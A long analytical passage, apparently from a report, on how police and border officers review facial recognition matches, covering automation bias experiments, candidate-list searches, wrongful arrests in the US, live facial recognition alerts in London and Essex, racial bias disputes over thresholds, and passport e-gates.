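Officers usually know more about a person than a face shows. A traveller may give a nervous answer, or a detective may know that the suspect has a record. Such information could help them catch a machine's error, a benefit that experiments with isolated faces would miss, but it could also mislead them. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* points out that details such as the severity of a crime or a colleague's earlier conclusion have biased forensic scientists. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether such details bias face matching.

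A colleague's decision may sway a reviewer about as much as a machine's answer. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels supposedly from a person swayed volunteers as much as a computer's did. But the volunteers had no working relationship with the supposed person, and contradicting a superior would probably be harder.

Fear of blame could make officers much less willing to overrule the machine, even when they have good reason to. An officer who wrongly overrules it has to explain why, while one who accepts its error can say they followed its advice. Estévez Almenzar cites research suggesting that people can feel detached from decisions they delegate to machines. Targets for cases cleared per hour would probably discourage officers further, because looking into a disagreement takes time. These suspicions are reasonable, but the face-matching experiments described here did not put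 participants under either pressure.

None of these studies followed people through months of work with a machine. The practice experiments took participants about ten minutes, and the time-pressure experiment took about 22. After months without seeing the machine fail, officers might stop looking closely at the faces. They might also learn which kinds of photograph it handles badly, but only if someone tells them when it has been wrong.

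### What the laboratory can still show

Researchers' main defence of laboratory studies is that the experimenter knows the right answers. A border agency can count the impostors its officers catch, but not the ones they let through. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* notes that the scale of passport fraud by impostors at the UK border is unknown. If officers catch ten impostors one year and five the next, they may have become less careful, or fewer impostors may have come.

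Experiments can also change one thing at a time. If a port introduces new software, installs new lighting and hires extra staff in the same month, nobody can tell which change reduced the errors. A researcher who randomly assigns people to see a verdict or a score can attribute the difference between the groups to what they saw.

There is also a case for using untrained participants. Estévez Almenzar points out that they are easier to recruit in large numbers, so researchers can detect smaller effects. Hua and colleagues add that, as these systems spread, people with little or no face-matching experience may well have to supervise them. They also stress that people with a machine consistently do worse than the machine alone, both in face matching and in fields such as luggage screening. That consistency is somewhat reassuring, but face-matching studies that all use amateurs, short sessions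 and frequent machine errors could all be wrong in the same way.

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to the job than its size. Labels shifted people's cut-offs in several experiments with different faces and participants, so they probably affect officers as well. The percentages depend on the face pairs, the share of mismatches and the machine's error rate, all of which the researchers chose. In one experiment, participants accepted 21% of lookalikes. An agency that used this figure to predict how many impostors would get past its officers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. To measure its own rate, it would have to slip cases with known answers into its officers' ordinary work.

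## Candidate lists in police investigations

When police search a database for an unknown suspect, a reviewer picks one face or none from the candidate list, and an investigator decides what to do next. If the reviewer picks the wrong person and nobody notices, the police may arrest someone whose only link to the crime is a resemblance.

### One search, step by step

Suppose a man robs a shop in Leeds and a camera above the till films him. British police would search for him roughly as follows, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software:

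1. Officers collect the footage and choose an image of the robber's face, known as the probe image.
2. They send it to an operator with special training in facial recognition.
3. The software compares the probe image with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, which are photographs of people in police detention. It returns a candidate list.
4. The operator, who is the reviewer in this arrangement, compares the faces and confirms one candidate or rejects them all.
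5. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer looks at the faces again and considers the other evidence.

The investigator can then arrest the candidate, or first show the candidate's photograph to a witness.

The search can only find people who are in the database. If the robber has never been in custody, every face on the list belongs to someone else. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database also includes large numbers of people whom police never charged. Someone whom police once detained by mistake can therefore appear on a candidate list years later, even if a neighbour who isn't in the database looks more like the robber.

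### Why a list is harder than a single pair

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 19 million photographs returns about 19 wrong candidates, all of whom look like the robber. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained people accepted 21% of lookalikes whose scores fell just short of the threshold for that rate. If a reviewer judges these 19 candidates independently and has a chance *a* of accepting each one, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*)¹⁹.

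| Chance of accepting each wrong candidate | Chance of accepting at least one of 19 |
|---|---|
| 21% | 99% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 1% | 17% |

The first row is too pessimistic, because a reviewer who sees the whole list knows that at most one person on it can be the robber. But as the last row shows, even a reviewer who mistakes only one lookalike in 100 for the robber would still pick out an innocent person in about one search in six.

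In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested how accurately people judged candidate lists from software that screened passport applications for fraud. Participants saw an applicant's photograph with the eight most similar faces the software had found. Students gave the wrong answer for more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, but still gave the wrong answer for roughly three lists in ten.

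Algorithms have improved so much since then that these error rates are now mainly of historical interest. With good photographs, the software nearly always ranks the right person first if that person is in the database, so a reviewer no longer has to search the list. The reviewer still has to decide whether the top face belongs to the person in the probe image or to a stranger. When the person is not in the database, a better algorithm may just find a stranger who looks more like them.

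The order of the list can also mislead reviewers. In 2012 Dror, Wertheim and colleagues inserted altered lists into the ordinary casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, changing where the true match appeared. The examiners were more likely to falsely identify prints near the top of the list, sometimes when the correct print was further down. The result may not apply to faces, but the experiment is unusual because it tested professionals who thought they were working on real cases.

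The reliability of a confirmed match depends on how often the wanted person is in the database. Suppose that when the person is on the list, a reviewer picks the right face 70% of the time, a wrong face 10% of the time and nobody 20% of the time. When the person is absent, the reviewer picks a wrong face 20% of the time. The table shows the results of 1,000 searches by this imaginary reviewer.

| Share of wanted people who are in the database | Right person confirmed | Wrong person confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are wrong |
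|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 560 | 120 | 18% |
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 30% |
| 20% | 140 | 180 | 56% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. If a police force starts using searches for minor offences, whose culprits are less likely to have been in custody, its matches could therefore become less reliable without any change in its software or staff.

### The handover from reviewer to investigator

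The Home Office relies on two people to look at the faces, first the operator and then the investigator. If each accepted 21% of lookalikes and their errors were independent, both would accept about 4%. If the investigator always agreed with the operator, the figure would stay at 21%.

The truth is probably closer to the higher figure. The investigator sees only the lookalikes that have already fooled a trained colleague, and these are likely to be the hardest ones. The investigator also knows that the colleague said "match", and the experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that this may be as persuasive as a computer's answer.

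An investigator may also know less about the match than the operator, who has seen how blurred the probe image was and whether the next three candidates looked almost as similar to it. If the operator passes on only a name and a photograph, the investigator cannot tell whether the chosen candidate was a much closer match than the others.

Investigators can contribute much more by looking for evidence unrelated to the face, such as where the candidate was at the time of the crime, how tall the candidate is, and whether anything else links the candidate to the victim or the scene. A lookalike has no particular reason to have been near the scene, so these checks can expose errors that another look at the photographs would miss. The Home Office requires such checks before officers act on a match.

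### What inspectors found in Britain

Police do not always follow that rule. In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published an inspection of how forces and the National Crime Agency search for faces in existing images. CaraComp, a face recognition vendor, summarises the findings in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases, officers "placed excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks".

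This failure occurs after the handover, when the investigator is supposed to test the match against other evidence. The Home Office says users "always" seek corroboration, but the inspectors' wording shows that not every officer follows this rule. It does not show how common the failure is.

The inspectors also found that police did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and each one adds a person who could wrongly appear on a list. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had found similar weaknesses when it audited a sample of forces. The results were mixed, with gaps in training and record keeping, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

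### Bias in the database search and the dispute over its threshold

The Home Office had asked for the inspection after the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm behind the Police National Database. At the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the collection. But its errors were spread very unevenly across groups.

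The NPL measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a candidate anyway. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 such searches for each group, if each false result contains one wrong face and a reviewer accepts 21% of those faces.

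| Person in the probe image | Searches that return a wrong face | Wrong faces that survive review |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | about 1 |
| Asian | 400 | about 84 |
| Black | 550 | about 116 |

The Home Office says that trained users and investigators protect the public from this bias. Their review should reduce errors in every group, but if they catch the same share of errors in each group, the relative disparity will not change. Some reviewers could increase it, because people tend to be worse at comparing faces from racial groups they have less experience with.

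A higher threshold reduced the bias, but police forces objected to it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents it obtained with the Guardian, reports that the forces got the change reversed after complaining that searches now produced fewer potential suspects. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. (The inspectors' figure of 74% is for a later period.)

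Whether the forces had a good case depends on how many of the lists they lost included the right person. Of every 100 searches, 42 that had returned a list no longer did so at the higher threshold. If the NPL's rates held in live searches, at most about 6 of the original 56 lists would have contained only wrong faces, even if every search had been for a Black suspect who was not in the database. Most of the 42 lost lists would then have included the right person, and the police would have lost many real leads.

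The NPL's rates may not hold in live searches. The chance of a false result grows with the number of photographs searched, and images from crimes can be much worse than test photographs. The share of lists containing only innocent people could therefore be considerably higher than the test suggests. The forces could have answered this question by sampling the lost lists and finding out how many led to the right person. Even if most did, the lower threshold exposed mainly Black and Asian people to the extra false matches, while giving every victim of crime a better chance of an arrest.

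The ICO learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. If the new algorithm performs as well on police images as it did in testing, it would remove most of the reason for the dispute.

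In Scotland the main problem was missed matches. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate to poor custody photographs. A Police Scotland software fault saved photographs below the recommended minimum size and then compressed them, according to Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that the force searched 3,813 probe images against the national database in 2023–24. At a match rate of 2%, that would be about 76 matches. A reviewer cannot correct a missed match, because the right face is not on the candidate list.

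### The missing check in New York

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has a supervisor check the result of a search, but about 8,700 of its roughly 26,000 searches, a third, did not get this check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). The city's Department of Investigation, which oversees the police through an inspector general, published its report on 17 November 2026. It found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

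A search without the check may still produce a correct match, and a supervisor who only glances at a match before approving it may add very little. The NYPD could help show how much the check helps by comparing the 8,700 searches that lacked it with the other 17,300 or so. If a similar share of matches were wrong in both groups, the supervisors were probably catching few errors. The NYPD would need to know which matches were wrong and to account for the possibility that officers skipped the check mainly in urgent or obvious cases.

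### Three wrongful arrests

In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery man about 5 feet 6 inches tall had exposed himself to her. The NYPD's software returned six candidates from a camera image, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, The New York Times reported that August. An examiner chose Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches. A detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up, the woman picked it, and police arrested him in April.

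The examiner was comparing faces and may not have known either man's height, but at least the detective and the prosecutors could have stopped the error. The detective had the woman's description and could have compared it with Williams at the police station, if not earlier. Location data from Williams's phone placed him about 12 miles away at the time. The Chief reports that police held him for two days and that, according to his lawyer, prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them he had been nowhere near the scene. They eventually dropped it.

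In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a search for the local police, and the software gave Robert Dillon a score of 93%. Witnesses then picked his photograph from a line-up. Police arrested him in August 2024 at his home in Fort Myers, about 300 miles from the restaurant, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

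A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the right man, and the reviewer could have explained this when handing over the match. Dillon lived 300 miles away, so the investigator should have asked whether he had been in Jacksonville Beach that day. The distance did not prove his innocence, but it made it much less likely that he had been at the restaurant. Checking phone or bank records before arresting him might have answered the question.

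In 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. State police searched with a dim image from the shop's camera, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit police showed this photograph and five others to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. The contractor had watched the footage but had not been in the shop during the theft. Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

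The reviewer could have rejected the image as too poor to search. The investigator could have noticed that the contractor had not witnessed the crime, so the line-up only added another person's comparison of Williams with the same footage. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one without other evidence.

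### How a line-up can repeat the error

All three cases included a line-up, and in each one the witness's choice seemed to confirm what the software had found. This agreement is weaker evidence than an investigator might assume, because the police had put the person in the line-up for his resemblance to the culprit. The software had searched a large database for the face most like the culprit's, and a witness who remembers that face reasonably well will also tend to pick the person who resembles it most, even if he is innocent.

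The effect on the strength of the evidence can be large. Suppose a facial recognition match leaves an investigator thinking there is a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty. Suppose also that witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a line-up 50% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do, witnesses pick them 8% of the time. If the suspect is a close lookalike, they do so 30% of the time. These percentages are only for illustration. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of guilt after the witness picks the suspect:

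- ordinary innocent suspect: 50 / (50 + 8) = 86%
- lookalike found by software: 50 / (50 + 30) = 63%

An investigator who uses the calculation for an ordinary suspect will be far too confident, because the line-up adds some evidence but much less than it appears to.

Showing the witness a single photograph would be worse than a line-up, because the witness could not pick anyone else. Either procedure can also affect the witness's memory. A witness who has studied a suspect's photograph may later remember that face as the culprit's and sincerely identify the suspect in court. The computer match, the line-up and the courtroom identification may then seem to be separate pieces of evidence, although all three result from the same resemblance.

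Police could make line-ups more informative by choosing the other people in them from the same candidate list as the suspect. Everyone in the line-up would then look like the culprit, and an innocent suspect would stand out less. The better safeguard is evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or stolen goods in the suspect's home.

### What the searches achieve

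Police have good reason to use these searches, because a camera image of a stranger is of little use until someone identifies the person, and older methods are slow. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without facial recognition and typically minutes with it. In one case, Craig Walters followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police searched with camera images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021.

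In 2025 the inspectorate called for more searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that it urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to search any available images before closing an investigation. Its criticisms in 2026 do not contradict this advice. A search can be well worth running even when officers handle its results badly, and leaving a robbery unsolved also harms its victims.

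The alternatives to a facial recognition search also produce errors. If the police circulate a blurred image to colleagues or publish it, someone may name the wrong person, and studies of facial recognition rarely measure how often that happens. A fair comparison would weigh the errors of a search against the errors and delays of the methods it replaces. The South Wales study compared how quickly officers identified people, which does not show whether the identifications were correct.

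### Why no one knows the error rate of the whole chain

Calculating how often a search leads police to the wrong person requires knowing who was in each probe image. In most cases, police are searching because they don't know. A conviction does not prove that the software found the right person, because the evidence may include a line-up in which a witness picked the same wrong person. Police may also drop a suspect who is the right person because they have too little evidence.

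The number of known wrongful arrests is only a minimum. Legal Aid, which represents defendants in New York, has counted seven involving facial recognition in five years, according to The Chief. Dividing seven by the NYPD's 26,000 searches would not give a meaningful rate, because Legal Aid counts only cases it has seen, most searches never lead to an arrest, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty. Others may have been questioned at home without learning why the police had come.

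In Britain, the APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said there was no evidence that the database's bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". The lack of evidence is hard to interpret because forces do not always record their searches, and a person who never learns that a search produced their name has no reason to complain.

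Researchers cannot work out the error rate of the whole process by combining the error rates of the separate steps. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software without the operator, and laboratory studies test reviewers without an investigator. Multiplying the results would probably give a figure that is far too low, because it assumes that each step fails independently, when the same lookalike can fool the software, the operator, the investigator and the witness in turn.

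If police recorded the candidate list, the reviewer's choice, the other evidence and the outcome for every search, they could at least count how often later evidence contradicted a match. Many forces cannot yet do this. Computer Weekly reported that the review in Scotland found police there held almost no data on how they used these searches.

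## Live facial recognition alerts and the decision to stop someone

In live facial recognition, police point a camera at a street or station entrance, and software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they are looking for. If a face scores above the threshold, an alert shows it beside the watchlist photograph. Officers then have only seconds to assess the match because the person is walking past, whereas detectives have days to test a match from a database search against other evidence.

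*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes how police are meant to handle an alert. An operator in a van or control room compares the face on camera with the watchlist image and decides whether the match is credible. If it is, the operator radios a description to officers nearby, who find the person and ask for proof of identity. If the person has no document, the officers can scan their fingerprints.

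A reviewer at a desk has only the photographs, while an officer on the street can usually find out whether the alert is correct by talking to the person. But by then the police have already stopped someone in public and asked them to prove who they are. The check can also escalate. At a trial in Romford, officers could arrest people who refused a fingerprint scan and take them to a police station.

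### Two ways to count false alerts

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. POST reports that the cameras set off 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. For the calendar year 2025, SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts.

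Police usually quote false alerts as a share of the faces scanned, but they can also be counted as a share of alerts:

- share of faces: 10 / 3,000,000 = 0.0003%, or one in 300,000
- share of alerts: 10 / 2,077 = 0.5%, or about one in 208

A passer-by's chance of being wrongly picked out by the camera is the share of scanned faces that produce a false alert. For an officer looking at an alert, the chance that it is wrong is the share of alerts that are false, which depends heavily on how many people from the watchlist walk past. The table keeps the Met's rate of false alerts per face constant and changes only the number of correct alerts.

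| Correct alerts per million faces | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 690 (roughly the Met's figure) | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| 70 | 3.3 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 3.3 | 32% |
| 0 | 3.3 | 100% |

The case in the last row of the table has occurred in practice. British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One false alert is too few to estimate a rate, but it is about what the Met's rate would predict. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, still without an arrest from a match.

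The share of alerts that are false also depends less on how a force counts faces. Essex Police recorded four false alerts in its first 76 deployments. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, puts the number of faces at 2,586,230, while the Essex Police website gives "more than 108,000". The false alert rate is therefore about one in 650,000 faces or one in 27,000, depending on the count used, but false alerts make up about 1% of all alerts either way.

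At the Notting Hill Carnival, 95 of 96 live facial recognition alerts were false in 2017, but only 2 of 98 were false in 2025, according to Jacques (2025) in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*.

Even a correct alert does not always justify a stop. In 16 deployments listed on its website, Essex Police made 118 stops of people the software had correctly matched. The stops led to 44 arrests and 49 other recorded outcomes, leaving about 25 with neither. Watchlists can include people under court restrictions, and some of those stopped may have been obeying those restrictions. Out-of-date watchlists also cause stops. In Romford, officers stopped and questioned a 15-year-old boy after the software correctly matched him, although the courts had already dealt with his case.

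### What officers did with alerts in the London trials

Fussey and Murray watched officers during six of the Met's trials in 2018 and early 2019. The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 were the wrong person and 8 the right one.

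Fussey and Murray therefore describe 19% of the alerts as verifiably correct. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or the four who disappeared. If all 20 had been on the watchlist, the figure would be 67%. The true figure was probably much nearer 19%, since some of the rejected alerts had matched a person with someone of the other sex.

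The officers often missed the software's errors. Even if all 16 alerts they rejected were false, they still acted on at least 14 other false alerts. The untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues caught about four in five lookalikes, though they faced no time pressure and saw no alert that could sway them.

Experience seems to have helped officers judge alerts. They accepted the first seven alerts in the analysis, six of which were wrong, and did not reject one until midway through the third trial. At an early briefing, an officer called the system "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Such claims became less common in later trials, and officers rejected alerts more often.

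Fussey and Murray also found what they call a "presumption to intervene". Operators sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still comparing the faces, and every time they did so, officers tried to stop the person. At one trial, the practice was to intervene when operators disagreed. There was a practical reason to act quickly, since a person who walks on for another half-minute may be impossible to find. But acting quickly meant that an operator's doubts often came too late to prevent a stop.

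Some of those doubts were themselves mistaken. In three of the eight correct matches, at least one officer who looked at the images thought they showed different people or was coming to that view:

- In Soho, an officer left the van to stop a man while colleagues were starting to conclude, from the apparent difference in age, that he was not the person on the watchlist.
- Also in Soho, an officer who had arrested a correctly matched man later looked at the footage and immediately judged the match to be false.
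- In Romford, the control room rejected a match, but officers who had received it on a handheld device stopped the person anyway.

The 16 rejected alerts may therefore include some wanted people whom the police let go. There are too few cases to estimate how many.

In a later paper that also drew on trials in South Wales, Fussey, Davies and Innes argued that officers' discretion affects what the technology achieves, and that the technology in turn affects whom officers regard as suspicious. The software in these trials was much less accurate than today's, so the error rates no longer apply, but officers still face the same time pressure and risk of losing someone in a crowd.

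### Bias and the pause in Essex

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from Corsight. The force commissioned tests from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory, and paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. The pause became public in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit of the force.

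In both tests, volunteers walked past police cameras among the public, so the researchers knew who should set off an alert. Cambridge used 188 actors in Chelmsford. The NPL ran the software on footage from five London deployments in 2022, in which 401 volunteers had each been asked to walk past ten times.

In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the software found 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist at the threshold Essex uses, 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. In the Cambridge test it found 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The NPL's favourable conditions may explain part of the gap. The volunteers' watchlist photographs met the police standard for custody images, the days were sunny, and the volunteers had been told not to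 look down at their phones.

The gap greatly affects how many wanted people walk past unnoticed. Essex recorded 350 correct alerts before the pause. The software missed about 43 other people on the watchlist if it finds 89% of those who walk past, or about 340 if it finds 50.7%.

The bias that led to the pause was mainly in correct alerts. Cambridge found that the software was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other ethnic groups, so a wanted Black person would be more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. The NPL found a similar pattern, with 94% of Black men and 86% of white men identified, but the difference could have been due to chance. False alerts were rare in the Cambridge test, but Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people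 misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 4% of the time.

The Cambridge researchers suggested a lower threshold, according to Essex Police. That might narrow the gap between groups in correct alerts, but it would also produce more false alerts and could make their distribution less fair. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the NPL found that false alert rates differed significantly between groups. In the worst-affected group, the rate exceeded one in 1,000 faces, the limit suggested in national police guidance.

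Essex Police kept its threshold at 55. Its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the police's chief scientific adviser had recommended against going above 55 or, except in unusual circumstances, below 50. The force resumed deployments in April 2026. According to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the next 22 deployments produced 173 alerts, 143 stops and 57 arrests from 353,000 faces, with no false alerts.

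Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met stressed the small sample and said that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. But if a quarter of the people scanned were Black and the alerts were independent, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 2,400 times. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18 times. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation only if roughly half the people who passed the cameras were Black.

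The NPL points out that the make-up of the watchlist can affect which groups receive false alerts, so the algorithm may not be the cause of the imbalance. If many people on the list are Black, a Black passer-by has more potential lookalikes on it. Even if this explains the imbalance, it is no fairer to the people stopped.

### What audits and police records leave out

The ICO has audited how several forces handle facial recognition. In August 2025 it credited South Wales and Gwent police with having trained staff oversee the system, but the audit did not focus on the technology itself, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. It rated Essex's data protection in its use of live facial recognition "reasonable". The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to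 test routinely for bias. By August 2026 the ICO had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

These audits can show that a force trains its operators and requires them to check each alert. They do not measure how often the operators are right, and neither did the NPL, which left operators' decisions out of its test.

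Police records cannot fill this gap, because they often rely on the operator's judgement. Essex counts an alert as false if the operator rejects it or a later check shows that it was wrong. An operator who dismisses a correct alert therefore lets a wanted person go and adds a false alert to the statistics, and nobody discovers the mistake. False alerts can also go unrecorded. Of the 173 alerts after the restart, 30 did not lead to a stop, yet the force recorded no false alerts. Some of the 30 may have been repeat alerts for people whom officers had already stopped. If all 30 were false, which is unlikely, 17% of the alerts would have been false instead of none.

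Officers can also make a mistake after a correct alert. For one deployment, the Essex website lists 15 correct alerts, no false ones and one "incorrect intervention". It gives no explanation, but officers may have stopped the wrong person in the crowd. Testing the software alone would not reveal this kind of error.

### Whose suspicion is it?

Police forces say that the software only suggests a match and that an officer always decides whether to act. Their best evidence is that none of the Met's ten false alerts led to an arrest. Essex Police compares the technology with the alternative, an officer on a busy street trying to spot any of 1,000 wanted people from a folder of photographs. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, so that officer would probably miss most of them and might stop more innocent people, although there is no count of such stops.

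Critics reply that the alert creates suspicion before the officer has looked at the passer-by, whom the officer would otherwise have had no reason to notice. The officer first sees the face beside a wanted person's, already labelled as a match, and has a few seconds to disagree. The experiments on labels suggest that this would make officers more inclined to judge that the faces match. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, calls the cameras a "digital police line-up" and objects to innocent people facing identity checks.

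The critics are right about where the suspicion comes from, but the suspicion can still be well founded. At the Met's current error rate, an officer who believed every alert would be wrong about once in 208 alerts. An operator who rejected more than one in 200 correct alerts would make more mistakes than that officer, even if they caught every false one. At the rail stations, an officer who believed every alert would have been wrong every time. Alerts look the same in both places, so officers need to know how often alerts at that kind of location have been right.

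The absence of arrests shows that identity checks can correct the software's errors. It is weaker evidence that operators catch these errors when they compare the two faces, because officers may have discovered some of the errors only after stopping someone. An innocent passer-by avoids the stop only if the operator notices the error on the screen.

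## Automated gates and officers at the border

An automated passport gate, or e-gate, lets travellers through if the software matches their face to their passport, and sends the rest to an officer. Live facial recognition instead alerts an officer when it finds a match. E-gates suit a border because nearly everyone carries their own passport and checking them all by eye takes many staff. But if the software mistakes an impostor for the passport's owner, the gate opens without an officer having to make a decision.

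### From passport chip to open gate

A typical gate works as follows:

1. The traveller puts a passport on a reader, which scans the printed page and uses details from it to unlock the chip.
2. The gate reads the photograph in the chip and checks a digital signature, which would show if anyone had altered the data.
3. The agency's computers check the traveller's details against lists such as stolen passports and wanted people.
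4. A camera photographs the traveller, and software compares the picture with the one from the chip.
5. If the similarity score exceeds the threshold and the other checks find no problem, the gate opens. Otherwise the gate refers the traveller to an officer at a desk.

An officer often watches several gates at once. Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, notes that a person may monitor a system or make the final decision with its output in view. In an e-gate hall, the officer watching the gates monitors the system, and the officer at the desk makes the final decision.

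The officer watching the gates could stop an impostor whom the software has accepted, but has little time to do so. If each of five gates handles a traveller every 20 seconds, the officer has four seconds per traveller. Volunteers in experiments, who have nothing else to do, typically take five or six seconds to compare two faces. The officer must also watch for people slipping through behind someone else, and is probably more likely to notice odd behaviour than a face that doesn't quite match the passport photo.

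### Who reaches the desk

The officer at the desk mostly meets honest travellers whom the gate has wrongly rejected. The ratio of these travellers to impostors depends on the software and the photographs. The table assumes 100,000 travellers and software that accepts one impostor in 100. It includes only referrals caused by a low similarity score.

| Honest travellers the gate rejects | Number sent to the desk | Impostors among referrals, if 1 traveller in 1,000 is one | If 1 in 10,000 is one |
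|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (best algorithm in NIST's visa and border test) | about 140 | 41% | 7% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | about 5,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

Even in the bottom row, impostors are about 20 times as common at the desk as in the queue for the gates. This should help the officer, since people seem more willing to accept a doubtful face when impostors are rare. With poor software, though, nearly every referral is a false alarm, and the officer may start to blame rejections on bad lighting. Gates also refer people for reasons unrelated to their faces, such as a damaged chip. The officer can interpret a referral much better if the screen shows the reason for it.

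The desk also gives an impostor a second chance. If the software accepts a share *g* of impostors, and the officer accepts a share *h* of those it rejects, the share who get through is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *h*

In White and colleagues' test, passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else. With *g* at 1% and *h* at 14%, about 15 of every 100 impostors enter the country, one through the gate and 14 past the desk. Officers without gates would have let in 14, and the software alone would have let in one. So the gates save a great deal of labour but don't make this border any harder for an impostor to cross.

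The true value of *h* may be lower than 14%, because the impostors whom a good algorithm rejects tend to look less like the passport photograph, and because an officer who takes the rejection seriously can ask questions or examine a second document. But if impostors carry the passports of lookalikes and the software accepts ten of every 100, those ten will get through without meeting an officer.

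If a passport photograph blends two people's faces, each of them may resemble it closely enough to pass both the software check and the officer's. Ng cites research by Robertson and colleagues to support the view that AI is as susceptible to fraud attempts as people are.

### What officers learn from a gate

Ng's thesis studies trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust in a system to what the system can do. Its experiments used face-matching tests instead of working gates. Reliable AI support improved people's accuracy. In one experiment, AI support with limited reliability made participants more likely to answer "same" whether or not the faces matched. Showing a dissimilarity score beside a wrong answer did not help people calibrate their trust.

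The last experiment included face-matching professionals as well as novices, which few studies of machine advice have done. Both groups trusted the AI less when its advice was wrong, but they still performed worse on those pairs. The professionals seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to correct for it fully. This is some evidence that experience in comparing faces does not protect people from a machine's errors, although the test was done on a screen, and the same people might behave differently at a desk with a traveller in front of them.

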